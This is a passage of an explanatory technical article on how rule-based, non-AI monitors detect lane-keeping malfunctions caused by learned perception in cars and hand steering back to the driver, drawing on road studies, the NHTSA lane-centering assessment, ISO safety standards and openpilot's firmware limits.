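# Handing control back to the driver in lane-keeping assistance: how non-AI monitors detect malfunction of learned driving functions

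## Lane keeping assistance, learned perception and the return of control

Lane keeping assistance helps steer a car to keep it in its lane while the driver stays responsible for the driving. It includes lane centering, which steers continuously. The share of US vehicles with lane keeping assistance rose from 1.4 percent in model year 2015 to 86.3 percent in model year 2023, according to figures cited in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

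Lane-keeping systems find the lane mainly with a camera and typically interpret its images with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The network can misread a road in ways its designers did not anticipate, so they add non-AI monitors, which are simpler checks with no trained component, built from explicit rules, limits or physical models. A monitor is meant to detect a malfunction, meaning any unsafe output of the driving function, and return the steering to the driver while the car still has room in its lane. How well this works depends on what the monitor can measure and how many seconds the driver has left after the alarm.

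### From camera image to steering torque

A steering command begins with an image from a camera behind the windshield. A convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, finds the lane lines. The software then calculates the car's distance to each line and its heading relative to them, and combines these with the car's speed and acceleration, as Wei, Pfeffer and Edelmann describe in *State of the Art*, a review of lane keeping systems. *OpenLKA*, by Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), reports that these networks detect lanes with an accuracy above 97 percent on TuSimple, a standard set of test images. It adds that they still fail in bad weather, in poor light and on unconventional markings, partly because training data contain too few such scenes.

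The software then sets a target path. Wei and colleagues divide the task of following it into guidance and stabilization. In guidance, the software steers in advance for the curvature of the road ahead. In stabilization, it compares the car's actual position and heading with the target and steers to reduce the remaining error. Commercial cars commonly do this with a PID controller, a decades-old formula that adds up the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

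The controller's output reaches an electric motor in the steering system as a demand for torque. The front wheels turn and the car accelerates sideways. On a flat curve of radius R at speed v, staying in the lane takes a lateral acceleration of v²/R. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, assume that torque is proportional to lateral acceleration and derive how fast it must build up as a car enters a curve at constant speed:

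dT/dt ≈ K · v³ · d(1/R)/dx

Here T is the torque, K a constant of the car, and d(1/R)/dx the change in the road's curvature per metre travelled. Because speed is cubed, a car that enters the same curve at twice the speed needs its torque to rise eight times as fast. Designers set fixed limits on how strongly and how quickly the software may steer. These actuator limits can stop a wrong command from throwing the car sideways, but they also limit which curves the system can follow.

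Nearly every current lane-keeping system uses learned perception, and some also use learned planning. For example, openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program from comma.ai, has a network that outputs both lane lines and a predicted trajectory. Control is usually conventional, although researchers have tried neural networks there as well. A conventional controller offers little protection against errors in perception or planning, because perfectly tracking a wrong lane estimate still steers the car to the wrong place. Engineers also cannot find these errors beforehand by reading through the network. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes such models as black boxes that people cannot easily verify.

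### What the driver must do

Several driving functions with similar names require very different things of the driver. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, according to who steers, who watches the road and who steps in when something goes wrong.

| Function | What the car does | What the driver must do | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | Warns when the car drifts toward a line | Steer at all times and correct the drift | 0 |
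| Lane keeping near the line | Steers briefly when the car is about to leave the lane | Steer at all times | 0 |
| Lane centering | Steers continuously toward the middle of the lane | Watch the road at all times and take over when needed, with or without a request | 1, or 2 together with adaptive cruise control |
| Level 3 automated lane keeping | Steers, controls speed and watches the road | Stay able to drive and respond to a takeover request | 3 |

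Wei and colleagues call the systems in the second row Type I and those in the third Type II. Type I systems leave a corridor in the middle of the lane where the driver gets no help, so a driver who stops steering notices within seconds, a reminder that Type II systems don't provide.

At Level 3, the person becomes a fallback-ready user, which the international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) describes as someone who can resume driving within a time suited to the other activities the system allows. Level 2 makes no such allowance, so the driver must be ready to take over at any moment, even without a takeover request. A Level 2 car hands back only the steering, because the driver remains responsible throughout. Designers still cannot assume that the driver is watching. The same standard lists falling asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 system as an example of misuse, and it requires designers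 to address reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### How production systems fail in ordinary use

The road study by Wang and colleagues gives the broadest picture so far of where this chain fails in cars people can buy. It used more than 200 hours of driving in Florida, collected from the summer of 2024 on, in which drivers used lane keeping as much as they safely could. It also used more than 80 hours of everyday driving contributed by openpilot users around the world. Together, the data covered over 60 car models. The paper documenting the dataset gives a total of 389.1 hours. A device on the windshield recorded video and the messages on the car's internal data network. It also ran openpilot's vision network, without letting it steer, to measure the car's position in the lane.

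The researchers classed a distance of more than 0.25 m from the lane center as a significant deviation. They counted any distance beyond 0.65 m as a critical failure, along with every disengagement, when the system stopped steering. On straight, clearly marked roads in good visibility, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the center. The failures fell into three groups that match the steps of the chain.

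The most telling perception case involved a car on white pavement with white lines. It swung 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left, almost to the edge of the lane, while a large truck was passing on the left. The driver took over at once. In a planning case, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lines clearly but moved 0.4 m to the left where another lane merged, and then disengaged. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed centered where a lane split off, perhaps because its software follows whichever line does not change. Because these were different places, the comparison illustrates a possible difference in design but does not prove it.

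The largest failure was one of control. In a sharp left curve, an Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide to the right because its lateral acceleration rose too slowly for the bend. Wang and colleagues suspect a limit on torque or steering rate. If so, a safety limit kept the car from following the road. Most curves had a much smaller effect. The line the researchers fitted to their data implies that a curve of about 170 m radius shifts a car by only about 5 cm relative to a straight road, so an excursion of more than a metre is a different event from the usual outward drift.

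Faded markings, low contrast between paint and pavement, and sharp curves were the leading single causes. In the dataset paper, Wang and colleagues attribute more than 60 percent of the recorded disengagements to poor visibility. When several causes coincided, deviations often exceeded 0.8 m.

These results don't give a failure rate, because the researchers picked clips in which something had gone wrong. They also took lane position from another neural network applied to the same difficult road. Their definition of failure covers both a car that drifts 0.8 m with its steering still active, which is a malfunction, and a car that releases the steering in good time with a clear warning, which may be what a safety engineer would want.

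### Faults and insufficiencies

A malfunction can have one of two causes. The first is a fault, which the functional safety standard ISO 26262 defines as an abnormal condition in hardware or software, as reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* gives damage to a camera sensor as an example. Suppose the damaged camera sends the same frame repeatedly. The lane estimate freezes, and the car drives straight on when the road bends. A simple program can detect this fault because successive images from a moving car almost always differ, so a run of identical frames means that something has broken, whatever the road looks like.

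The second cause is an insufficiency, a wrong output from a system that works as built. The car on the white pavement is an example, since the account of that drive mentions no broken part. The paint and road surface were so similar in color and reflectivity that the lane detection could not separate them. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this type, which arise in systems free of faults, and identifies machine learning as an area where they matter particularly. The standard calls the circumstance that sets off the hazard, here the white pavement, a triggering condition. It also lists limited actuation as a possible insufficiency, which would cover the Ioniq 5 in the curve.

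Insufficiencies are harder to detect, partly because no component is broken. Frames arrive on time, memory is intact, every voltage is normal, and the network delivers a lane estimate in the usual format. To establish that the estimate is wrong, a monitor would need a reference to compare it with, and none exists on the road. ISO points out that a complete and objective description of a scene is possible only in simulation. In traffic, both sensors and human drivers work from a partial and possibly mistaken picture.

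Yang and colleagues tested the lane indicator on the dashboard, which shows the driver whether the system currently detects the lane. They had 39,800 seconds of difficult driving in 13 Toyota, Lexus, Hyundai and Honda car models, but no true label for any of those seconds. They compared three imperfect signals, which were the indicator, openpilot's confidence in its own reading of the same lane, and whether the driver made a hard steering input within the next three seconds. Each signal is either yes or no, so the three can combine in eight ways. A latent-class model, a method from medical testing for cases where no test is definitive, estimates each signal's error rates and the share of seconds with poorly perceivable markings by finding the values that best reproduce how often each combination occurred.

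By this estimate, the indicator showed "not detected" in only 47 percent of the degraded seconds, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 34 to 62. Honda's reached 79 percent, Toyota's 46 and Hyundai's 44. False alarms were also common, since only 30 percent of the "not detected" reports fell in seconds that the model classed as degraded. When openpilot's confidence stayed low for two seconds or more, the indicator never reacted in half of the stretches, and in the rest its median delay was zero. A faster indicator would therefore change little, because the main defect is that it often fails to react at all.

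Silent failure, a malfunction without a warning, was associated with movement in the lane. Yang and colleagues examined seconds in which the indicator showed a detected lane, openpilot's confidence was low and the driver was applying little torque. In 46 percent of these cases, the car's lateral position varied by more than 50 cm within the next three seconds, compared with 6 percent when both the indicator and openpilot showed the lane as visible. Part of this movement may be an artefact, because the measurements come from openpilot's lane readings, which are noisier when its confidence is low. However, the difference was just as large in daylight and on clear markings, where the readings are best.

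### Non-AI monitors and independence

A non-AI monitor has no more access to the true position of the lane than the network has, but it can reject outputs that break a rule. Wang and colleagues applied one such rule by hand when they checked openpilot's measurements. The distances to the left and right lines should add up to the width of the lane, nominally 3.35 m on the road in question, and the sum did stay nearly constant. A monitor that ran this check in software would raise an alarm when the network lost one line or jumped to the line beyond it, but it would miss an error that shifted both lines 0.8 m to the left, because the width would still be right. Every rule of this sort misses some errors, so the designer has to find rules that fail in different situations from the network.

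In the vocabulary that Ansys reproduces, two failures are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that a network misreads the lane in one second out of 10,000 and that a monitor misses one misreading in 100. If the two failures are independent, an undetected misreading occurs once in a million seconds, or about 280 hours of driving. If low sun blinds both the network and the monitor at once, the figure can approach one in 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. The monitor then adds almost no protection and may even give false comfort. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) therefore lets engineers divide a safety requirement between redundant elements only if the elements are sufficiently independent.

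Two components can share a weakness at several levels. If they share code, one programming error can disable both. If they share a processor or power supply, one electrical fault can disable both. If they use the same camera, dirt on the windshield affects both. Shared assumptions are the easiest to overlook. If a network and a rule both treat painted lines as the lane border, both will fail in a construction zone where the old lines are still visible, even if different companies wrote them for different chips.

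Vision systems on separate hardware may still make correlated errors, because a scene that is hard for one camera may also be hard for the other. Yang and colleagues had to allow for this even though the two systems in each car, the factory's and openpilot's, were developed separately. When they recalculated with correlated errors, the estimated share of degraded seconds that the indicator reported fell from 47 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. They could not measure the correlation itself, because the eight combinations supply only seven independent frequencies and the model already has seven unknowns.

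Designers can make a monitor independent of the camera by building it on other sensors, such as those for steering angle and the car's rate of turn. However, the less a monitor relies on the camera, the less it can detect about the lane. A monitor that uses only these other sensors can detect when the car is turning harder than a fixed limit allows, but it has no view of the road, so it cannot determine whether a gentle turn follows the lane or leaves it.

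### The stages before the car leaves its lane

Even a monitor that detects the right thing helps only if the rest of the process fits into the time available. The malfunction begins when the steering acts on a wrong estimate. Detection takes time because most checks wait until a value has stayed out of bounds for a while; a shorter wait catches errors sooner but produces more false alarms. The software then chooses between a warning, weaker steering and a complete release. The alert has to reach the driver as a sound, a light or a vibration, and the driver has to look up, understand what is wrong and get their hands on the wheel. When the driver corrects the steering, the car continues sideways for a moment before the new steering angle takes effect.

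The sum of these times must be shorter than the time the car needs to reach the line. The fault-tolerant time interval is the longest time a fault may act before it can lead to a hazardous event. A car 1.85 m wide in the middle of a 3.35 m lane has only 0.75 m on each side, and about 0.9 m in a 3.7 m lane. Wei and colleagues give the simplest estimate of the time to line crossing, the distance to the line divided by v · sin ψ, where v is the speed and ψ the angle between the car's heading and the line. By this estimate, a car travelling at 108 km/h, 0.9 m from the line and heading one degree towards it, reaches the line in 1.7 seconds.

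In a silent failure, the system does not detect the problem, decide on a response or alert the driver, so the driver has to notice the drift by eye or through the steering wheel before responding. Wang and colleagues observe that drivers often have little or no time to react when lane keeping fails or the car strays far from the center.

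## A model safety design for lane centering: the NHTSA study and the safety standards

Decisions that engineers make before writing any code determine what a monitor has to detect and how fast. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, works through those decisions for a generic lane-centering system. It follows the concept phase of the first edition (2011) of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard. In that phase engineers list what can go wrong, rate each hazard and set requirements, without yet choosing components. The study's requirements are examples without legal force, but they lay out a complete scheme in public, which carmakers seldom do for their own products.

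### Five hazards

The analysts began with 24 functions, such as detecting the left lane marking or calculating the steering torque. They applied seven guidewords to each function, each describing a way it can go wrong. The torque calculation, for example, can give no result, too much torque, too little, torque in the wrong direction, torque when the car is already on its path, an intermittent value or a constant one. The analysts identified 153 malfunctions this way, of which 113 could endanger someone. They also used systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding commands that are unsafe in a particular situation, and identified 48 such commands and 1,005 possible causes, from software errors to corroded plugs.

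The analysts merged the results into five hazards. The letters in the table are integrity levels, from A to D (the strictest), which set how rigorously engineers must prevent each hazard.

| Hazard | What happens | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient steering | The system steers too weakly to keep the car in the lane | B | D |
| Excessive steering | The system steers the car out of the lane, or overcorrects and leaves it on the other side | D | D |
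| Unexpected loss | The system switches off without warning | B | D |
| Improper transition | The driver gets too little time, the system does not let go, or the driver is unsure who is steering | B | D |
| Interference | The system obstructs another one, such as stability control | B | D |

The study restates each hazard as a safety goal, such as preventing excessive steering that leads to a lane departure or ensuring a proper transition of control. Each goal has the same level as its hazard. The fourth hazard covers the moment when neither the car nor the driver is steering, so the study treats returning control as a source of danger as well as a remedy for other dangers.

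### Integrity levels and controllability

An integrity level combines three ratings. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how common the driving situation is. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how well the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. ISO 26262 gives the result in a lookup table, whose entries follow a simple sum. Provided that none of the ratings is zero:

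S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A

Anything lower is labeled QM, for quality management, which means a company's ordinary quality processes are enough. Changing controllability by one step therefore moves the level by one letter.

The design accounts for the driver's response through controllability ratings: C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable) and C3 (difficult or impossible to control). As a rough guide, an annex to ISO 26262 associates C1 with harm that at least 99 percent of drivers would avoid, C2 with at least 90 percent and C3 with less than 90 percent.

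The separate volume of appendices to NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) gives ratings for 48 driving situations, which differ in speed, type of road, presence of pedestrians and whether the driver is carrying out a manoeuvre. Each hazard is assigned the highest safety integrity level it receives in any situation. For a Level 1 car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, a lane departure could kill (S3) and the situation is very common (E4). If the system steers too weakly, the analysts expect the driver to correct it easily (C1), so the sum is 3 + 4 + 1, which gives level B. If it steers too strongly, they rate controllability C3, which gives level D. Below 40 km/h, excessive steering never rates above B.

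These ratings are expert judgments, and the appendices contain at least one inconsistency. Hitting a pedestrian at low speed on an undivided main road is rated S3 in the table for insufficient steering but S1 in the table for excessive steering, although the collision is the same. This doesn't affect the result, because both rows are rated QM and more serious situations determine the result. The analysts also had little data to check their judgment against. US crash databases had no code for lane-keeping failures, and a search of owners' complaints to NHTSA found 12 relevant ones.

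Becker and colleagues' D rating for excessive steering also assumes that nothing limits the torque the system can apply. They mention that real designs may limit it, for instance to 3 newton-metres in either direction, so that the driver can overpower the motor by hand. With such a limit, controllability for an engaged driver might be C1 rather than C3, and the rest of the software would need to meet only level B. The limit itself would have to meet level D, because the lower ratings would depend on it.

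### When the driver is not engaged

Becker and colleagues doubted that designers could count on a Level 2 driver to take over without notice, because several reports had already described drivers misusing such systems. They cite a study of lane departure warnings in which disengaged drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration, and their cars went up to about a metre over the line. They also cite work suggesting that it takes roughly 10 seconds for a driver's attention to return to the road.

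The NHTSA study therefore rates Level 2 twice, once for a design that ensures the driver stays involved ("engaged") and once for a design that does not ("not engaged"), where the driver may be reading or texting when the system fails. When the driver is not engaged, controllability for insufficient steering on the divided highway goes from C1 to C3, which raises the sum from 8 to 10 and the integrity level from B to D. The other B-rated hazards also go to D, the same integrity level as in a Level 3 car.

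The difference between the two columns of the table is thus a property of the car. A manufacturer that wants to work to level B has to show that its driver monitoring keeps people engaged. If the monitoring is weak, level B is unjustified however well the steering software works.

Becker and colleagues assumed that Level 1 and Level 2 systems switch off when they detect an inattentive driver, in line with products of the time. One owner's manual described an alert and a shutdown within five seconds. Yet they also list switching off while the driver is not engaged as an unsafe command, since it may leave nobody steering. In the appendices, NHTSA rates deactivation with a disengaged driver as hazardous, even though it is the intended response, and rates a system that fails to switch off as not hazardous. In the main report's test scenarios, if a fault occurs while the driver is not engaged,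 the system should keep steering until the driver is back.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

Everything a safety mechanism does has to fit into the fault-tolerant time interval, the time a fault may act before it can lead to a hazardous event. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 divides that work into two parts:

detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Detection time runs from the fault until a monitor detects it. Reaction time runs from detection until the car reaches a safe state, or at least a temporary mode in which it can safely continue for a while. Becker and colleagues treat the two as a single interval in which the system must identify and mitigate a fault, and add that for many serious malfunctions this interval is well under a second. Their requirements mostly give "TBD" (to be determined) where a number is needed, such as for how quickly the controller must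 compute a correction.

In an invented example, a fault turns the wheels on a straight road so that the car accelerates sideways at 3 m/s², starting 0.9 m from the lane line. The car moves ½ · 3 · t² metres sideways in t seconds, so without intervention it reaches the line after 0.77 seconds. A driver who needs 0.7 seconds to respond to the alert has practically no chance of keeping the car in its lane.

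If a monitor detects the fault in 0.1 seconds and removes the torque in another 0.1, the car has moved only 6 cm. It keeps the heading it has picked up, so it still drifts at 0.6 m/s and reaches the line 1.4 seconds later. The driver with the 0.7-second response can correct the drift if the alert sounds when the torque ends. If detection and reaction together take 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2, the car has moved 24 cm and drifts at 1.2 m/s. That leaves 0.55 seconds, which is too short for the same driver. The true margins are smaller in both cases because a real steering system would not return to straight ahead at once. An extra 0.2 seconds in the electronics can therefore leave an alert driver too little time to respond, and a driver who needs 10 seconds would be too late in either case.

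Removing the torque works less well in a bend. At 108 km/h, a curve of 450 m radius requires a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². If the system releases the steering there and the wheels straighten, the car accelerates toward the outside of the lane at 2 m/s² and reaches the line in about 0.95 seconds. The monitor's response to excessive steering has then caused insufficient steering, so the safe reaction depends on the road as well as the fault.

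### Safe states and warnings

Becker and colleagues list six possible safe states:

- restrict the system, for example to certain roads or lower speeds
- fall back to lane keeping near the line or to a lane departure warning
- switch off after a set period
- switch off immediately
- slow down and steer to the side of the road
- slow down and stop in the lane with the hazard lights on

Switching the system off immediately is acceptable only at Level 1, or at Level 2 with an engaged driver. The analysts argue that a controlled stop, even in a traffic lane, may be better than letting a broken system continue at full speed. They acknowledge that some of these states would count as unsafe in other circumstances.

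The slower options need spare equipment to keep steering after a fault. With two controllers, the system can detect a disagreement but can't tell which one is wrong, so it can only use the disagreement to trigger a shutdown. With three, it can follow the two that agree and keep steering. Becker and colleagues also describe a cheaper design that plans the car's path a short time ahead. If the lane-centering electronics then fail, the steering follows the stored path while the driver takes over. If the steering motor fails, the car can turn by braking the wheels on one side. They consider a plain shutdown design generally sufficient if the driver is engaged. If engagement can't be assumed, they call for a detailed analysis of each use.

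The warnings get stronger as the situation becomes more urgent. The first three safe states trigger an amber light. Immediate shutdown and the two kinds of stop trigger a red light, a chime and a text message. Vibration in the seat or wheel can be added, though the analysts suggest first testing how drivers react to vibration while the steering is changing. The alert must also not cause panic or confusion.

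### What each component has to check

The study derives 47 functional safety requirements from the ISO 26262 process and 26 more from the wider hazard analysis. Nearly half concern the control module. Those that matter most for monitoring are:

| Component | Checks |
|---|---|
| Control module | Detect its own electronic failures; check each calculated torque; go to a safe state and alert the driver if the torque exceeds its limit |
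| Lane sensors | Report often enough; where sensors of different types back each other up, show that comparing them works as well as comparing identical ones |
| Driver awareness sensors | Report often enough; keep false alarms within what the safety analysis allows |
| Steering | Carry out a request within a set time; report any request it has not carried out and any loss of performance |
| Driver display | Show whether the system is on; confirm that a commanded warning really appeared |

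ISO 26262 grades such checks by the errors they detect. In the study's sensor example, a check with low coverage detects a value that is out of range or stuck. Medium coverage also includes detecting a constant offset, and high coverage further includes detecting oscillation. Detecting the frozen camera image described earlier would require only low coverage.

The monitor may have a lower rating than the part it checks. Becker and colleagues call for level B in diagnostics for a D-rated element, and only QM for elements rated B or A. So if a manufacturer rates insufficient steering at B because it assumes an engaged driver, ordinary software can serve as the monitor. The assumption about the driver therefore weakens the requirements on both the system and its monitor.

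One requirement covers silent failure, in which the function is lost without a warning. For each use of the system, the manufacturer must validate that the driver would still have enough time to resume steering. The only exception is for designs with full redundancy of identical components. The study gives no method or time for the validation.

### Unintended steering from cause to driver

Becker and colleagues mention electromagnetic interference as one cause of excessive steering. It can corrupt the speed signal on its way from the brake system to the control module. If the module receives a speed well below the real one, it commands too much steering, because a car needs more steering at low speed to make the same correction.

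The hazard is excessive steering, rated level D, and the safety goal is to prevent a lane departure. For hazards at levels C and D, the appendices describe three-level monitoring, using power steering as the example. A main controller runs the system, and an auxiliary controller can shut down the main controller but cannot steer.

At the first level, the main controller repeats its calculation by a different method and compares the results. The results agree here because both calculations use the same wrong speed. At the second level, the auxiliary controller collects the inputs independently and does its own calculation. It finds the error if it gets the speed from another source, such as the individual wheel sensors, but misses it if it reads the same corrupted message. The third level is a quiz, in which the auxiliary controller sends test questions with known answers. The main controller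 passes because it is working correctly, so only the second level can expose this fault. The torque limit still applies even if the fault goes undetected.

Once the monitor has found the mismatch, the system goes to a safe state. If the driver is engaged, it can switch off at once, with a red light and a chime. Otherwise it has to keep running on a channel with a correct speed while it alerts the driver to take back control. The driver must then steer, and the controllability rating given at the start rests on an assumption about whether enough drivers would do so in time.

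In the proposed tests, engineers drive the car at 40 to 100 km/h along the middle of its path on an undivided road and inject faults, such as a false torque command, a wrong rate of turn or swapped signals for the left and right lane markings. The car passes if it stays in the lane or reaches the appropriate safe state. The tests do not evaluate the driver's behaviour, which Becker and colleagues note would take a separate human factors study, so a system can pass them all with a wrong controllability rating.

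### Misread lanes and the limits of fault analysis

The monitoring handles a misread lane line much worse than a corrupted speed. The controller can pass the checks at all three levels because it is healthy and its arithmetic is correct, while the error lies in what the camera software reports. Becker and colleagues limited their main analysis to malfunctions of the electronics and called for a separate study of perception failures. Still, one of the 26 additional requirements is that the control module detect such failures, including those due to weather, lighting, skid marks and ghost markings. The requirement includes no method for this, the hardest task that a non-AI monitor for lane keeping could have.

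In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual practice misses this kind of error. Their example, from engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, is a Level 2 system that permits hands-off driving only on motorways. The perception software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

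Abbaspour and colleagues rate this scenario S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262. The sum is 6, so the function is labeled QM and given no safe state, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for activating the system in the right place. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a fault, requires further analysis of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, however rare the situation, so it does require analysis of this scenario. They conclude that a QM rating does not show whether a learned component is harmless, and that engineers who stop at that rating will miss such hazards.

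The best reply is that ISO 26262 was never meant to find them. The two standards divide the work, and a company that applies both, as the field already expects, will examine the scenario. The fault-based analysis in this example also includes the hazard, as unintended activation, with the same severity and controllability. It received a QM because the exposure rating was low and the analysis assumed that the driver could probably keep control. Becker and colleagues would choose C3 for a driver who is not engaged, which would raise the level to ASIL A. Fault-based design is also useful in practice because some of its protections work whatever the cause. For example, a torque limit prevents a violent swerve equally well after a short circuit or a misread shadow.

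This reply answers the criticism of the standard better than the criticism of practice. A limit does not prevent a gentle turn toward the wrong line, and an analysis that looks for causes only among electronic faults will not show which road surfaces cause the network to make errors. But the example is weaker evidence than it appears, because Abbaspour and colleagues do not measure the remaining risk and only assume, for the sake of discussion, that it is unacceptable.

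### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for cars

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements both older standards. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a cycle that begins with safety requirements for the learned component and continues after the vehicle is sold. Its most distinctive addition is to treat training data as part of the design. Engineers link each safety requirement to requirements for the dataset and must be able to trace these links in both directions. For the white lines on white pavement in the Florida road study, this would mean a requirement to recognise low-contrast markings, a matching set of images and a test on such roads. The standard also calls for monitoring in operation and for renewed approval before a modified component returns to use.

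Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the method with requirements for the software that decides whether the car is on a permitted road. The software must compute a confidence score from several sensors at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, it must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, with a driver alert and controlled braking. The comparison with 0.80 is a simple rule, but the score comes from the perception system itself, so the rule doesn't trigger when the network is wrong but its confidence score stays high.

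The example also shows how hard it is to write numerical requirements well. One requirement sets a minimum of 99 percent correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors among the 180,000 classifications made in ten hours. The two limits are consistent only if the second counts something else, such as errors that persist after filtering. The requirements are a proof of concept, but a monitor with a threshold based on the 99 percent limit would behave very differently from one with a threshold based on the ten-hour limit.

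### Guidance on AI in safety functions, and Ladkin's objection

Outside the car industry, the standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed learned components in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. The report divides AI into a model, which holds what the system has learned, and an algorithm, which uses the model and current inputs to produce a result such as a prediction. Engineers can often check the algorithm by established methods because it resembles an ordinary software library, but the model is harder to check.

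Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that this scheme leaves out an important class of systems. His example is a modified F-15 fighter on which NASA tested a neural network that adjusts the flight controls so that a pilot can still fly the aircraft after damage. In that system, a model of the aircraft and its surroundings feeds a learned controller. The scheme does not fit if the controller is the "algorithm", because the controller contains the network, embodies the purpose of the whole system, and outputs commands to the control surfaces instead of a prediction. An error in the controller can directly cause harm, and established methods cannot verify it. Ladkin concludes that the report will not provide adequate safety guidance for such controllers. He adds that the report's informal status offers little reassurance, because courts may still read it as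 the profession's view of good practice.

The reply depends on what counts as the algorithm. If the network's trained weights are the model and the program that multiplies them with the inputs is the algorithm, then the learned controller is a model plus an algorithm, and the program is indeed much like a library. As for the commands, the report names prediction only as an example of an output. Ladkin notices this, yet he calls the difference irreconcilable without examining other outputs. His complaint that the report never defines "model" and "algorithm" is stronger, since the dispute could hardly arise if it did. The objection also has more force for a network that continues to learn in flight, because its model changes after the engineers have checked it.

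The scheme fits most lane keeping well enough, because the network's estimate of the lane or path is a prediction. Ladkin's case is relevant when a network commands the steering directly.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which has one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. Because the series is a technical specification, it can set requirements that a product must meet to conform. All three parts were still drafts in 2025.

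### Three ways to contain a learned component

TR 5469 describes three architectures that limit the harm a learned component can do, and they suit lane keeping to different degrees.

The first pattern pairs the learned component with a non-AI backup and a switch. A monitor checks for signs of trouble, such as inputs unlike those the network was trained on, and switches to the backup if it finds any. This requires a capable backup, but a conventional program without a usable lane estimate has no path to follow, except perhaps a stored one for a second or two. In supervised driving, the real backup is the driver, who may need 0.7 to 10 seconds to take over. The pattern therefore works only with something else that keeps the car in its lane in the meantime.

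Another option is to run several learned components and compare or vote on their results. Of the three options, only this one checks the position of the lane itself, since two networks that place the line 0.8 m apart cannot both be right. The comparison can be a simple program, but its value depends on the networks failing on different roads. Training them on different data or giving them different sensors helps, but does not rule out shared errors. When two networks disagree, the system cannot tell from the disagreement which one is wrong, so it still has to ask the driver to take over. A third network would allow a vote, but it adds cost and may make the same errors as the others.

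The remaining architecture places a supervisor between the learned component and the actuators to enforce fixed limits on commands. Ladkin also puts any safety function for a learned controller there. This architecture suits lane keeping best, because the physics of a car gives clear bounds for torque, steering rate and lateral acceleration, and a small program can enforce them within milliseconds without interpreting an image. Openpilot's safety code, which checks the program's steering commands, is an example. The supervisor does not stop a wrong command that stays within the limits.

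## openpilot: fixed safety rules around a neural network

The driver assistance program openpilot uses the supervisor pattern. A neural network plans the path, and separate firmware with fixed rules decides which of the resulting commands reach the car. Openpilot's maker, comma.ai, which George Hotz founded in 2015, sells a device that owners fit to their cars to replace the factory lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. It supports more than 325 models from 27 brands and has more than 30,000 users in the United States, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*. The code that runs in the car is open source, so outsiders can examine limits that carmakers usually keep private.

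### From the network's path to a steering command

The device's road cameras deliver 20 images a second. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), an outside reading of the code, describes two networks that process them. The first condenses the images into a list of 1,024 numbers. The second takes these lists from the last two seconds and outputs the curvature and acceleration the car should have next. A conventional control program, which runs 100 times a second, turns the curvature into a steering torque or, on some cars, a steering angle.

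The image network still outputs lane lines, but they serve mainly for display and do not determine the path. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai began shipping networks in 2021 that were trained to drive without reference to lane lines or any hand-coded features. This makes a simple monitor harder to build, because the lane-width check described earlier would test an output that no longer steers the car. The steering network could plan a path into the next lane while the displayed lines were correct.

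### What the firmware checks

Every command from the main computer to the car's internal data network passes through a microcontroller called the panda. Its firmware has no trained component and receives no images. The code comes from *opendbc*, comma.ai's library for communicating with cars. According to the library's documentation, the panda can send nothing to the car when it powers up. The main software first has to select a safety mode, normally the one written for that make of car. The release firmware disables a development mode that lets every message through.

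Even after a mode is selected, the panda blocks all steering commands from the main computer whenever the firmware variable "controls_allowed" is false. The variable becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it. Pressing the brake pedal must always make it false immediately, according to comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, so a driver can brake to end the steering even if the main software has gone wrong. Pressing the accelerator originally had the same effect. Drivers can now choose to keep the steering on while they accelerate, and the firmware then blocks openpilot's own acceleration and braking commands.

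The company's current documentation page, *Safety*, names only the brake pedal and the cancel button as guaranteed ways to switch openpilot off. A driver who notices a drift will probably turn the steering wheel first, and then has to work against the motor until openpilot stops steering. The panda therefore also limits how much torque openpilot can request and how quickly the request can grow. In an earlier version for Toyota cars, the command could range from −1,500 to 1,500 units and needed at least 1.5 seconds to rise from zero to the maximum. At 100 commands a second, that allows an increase of 10 units per command.

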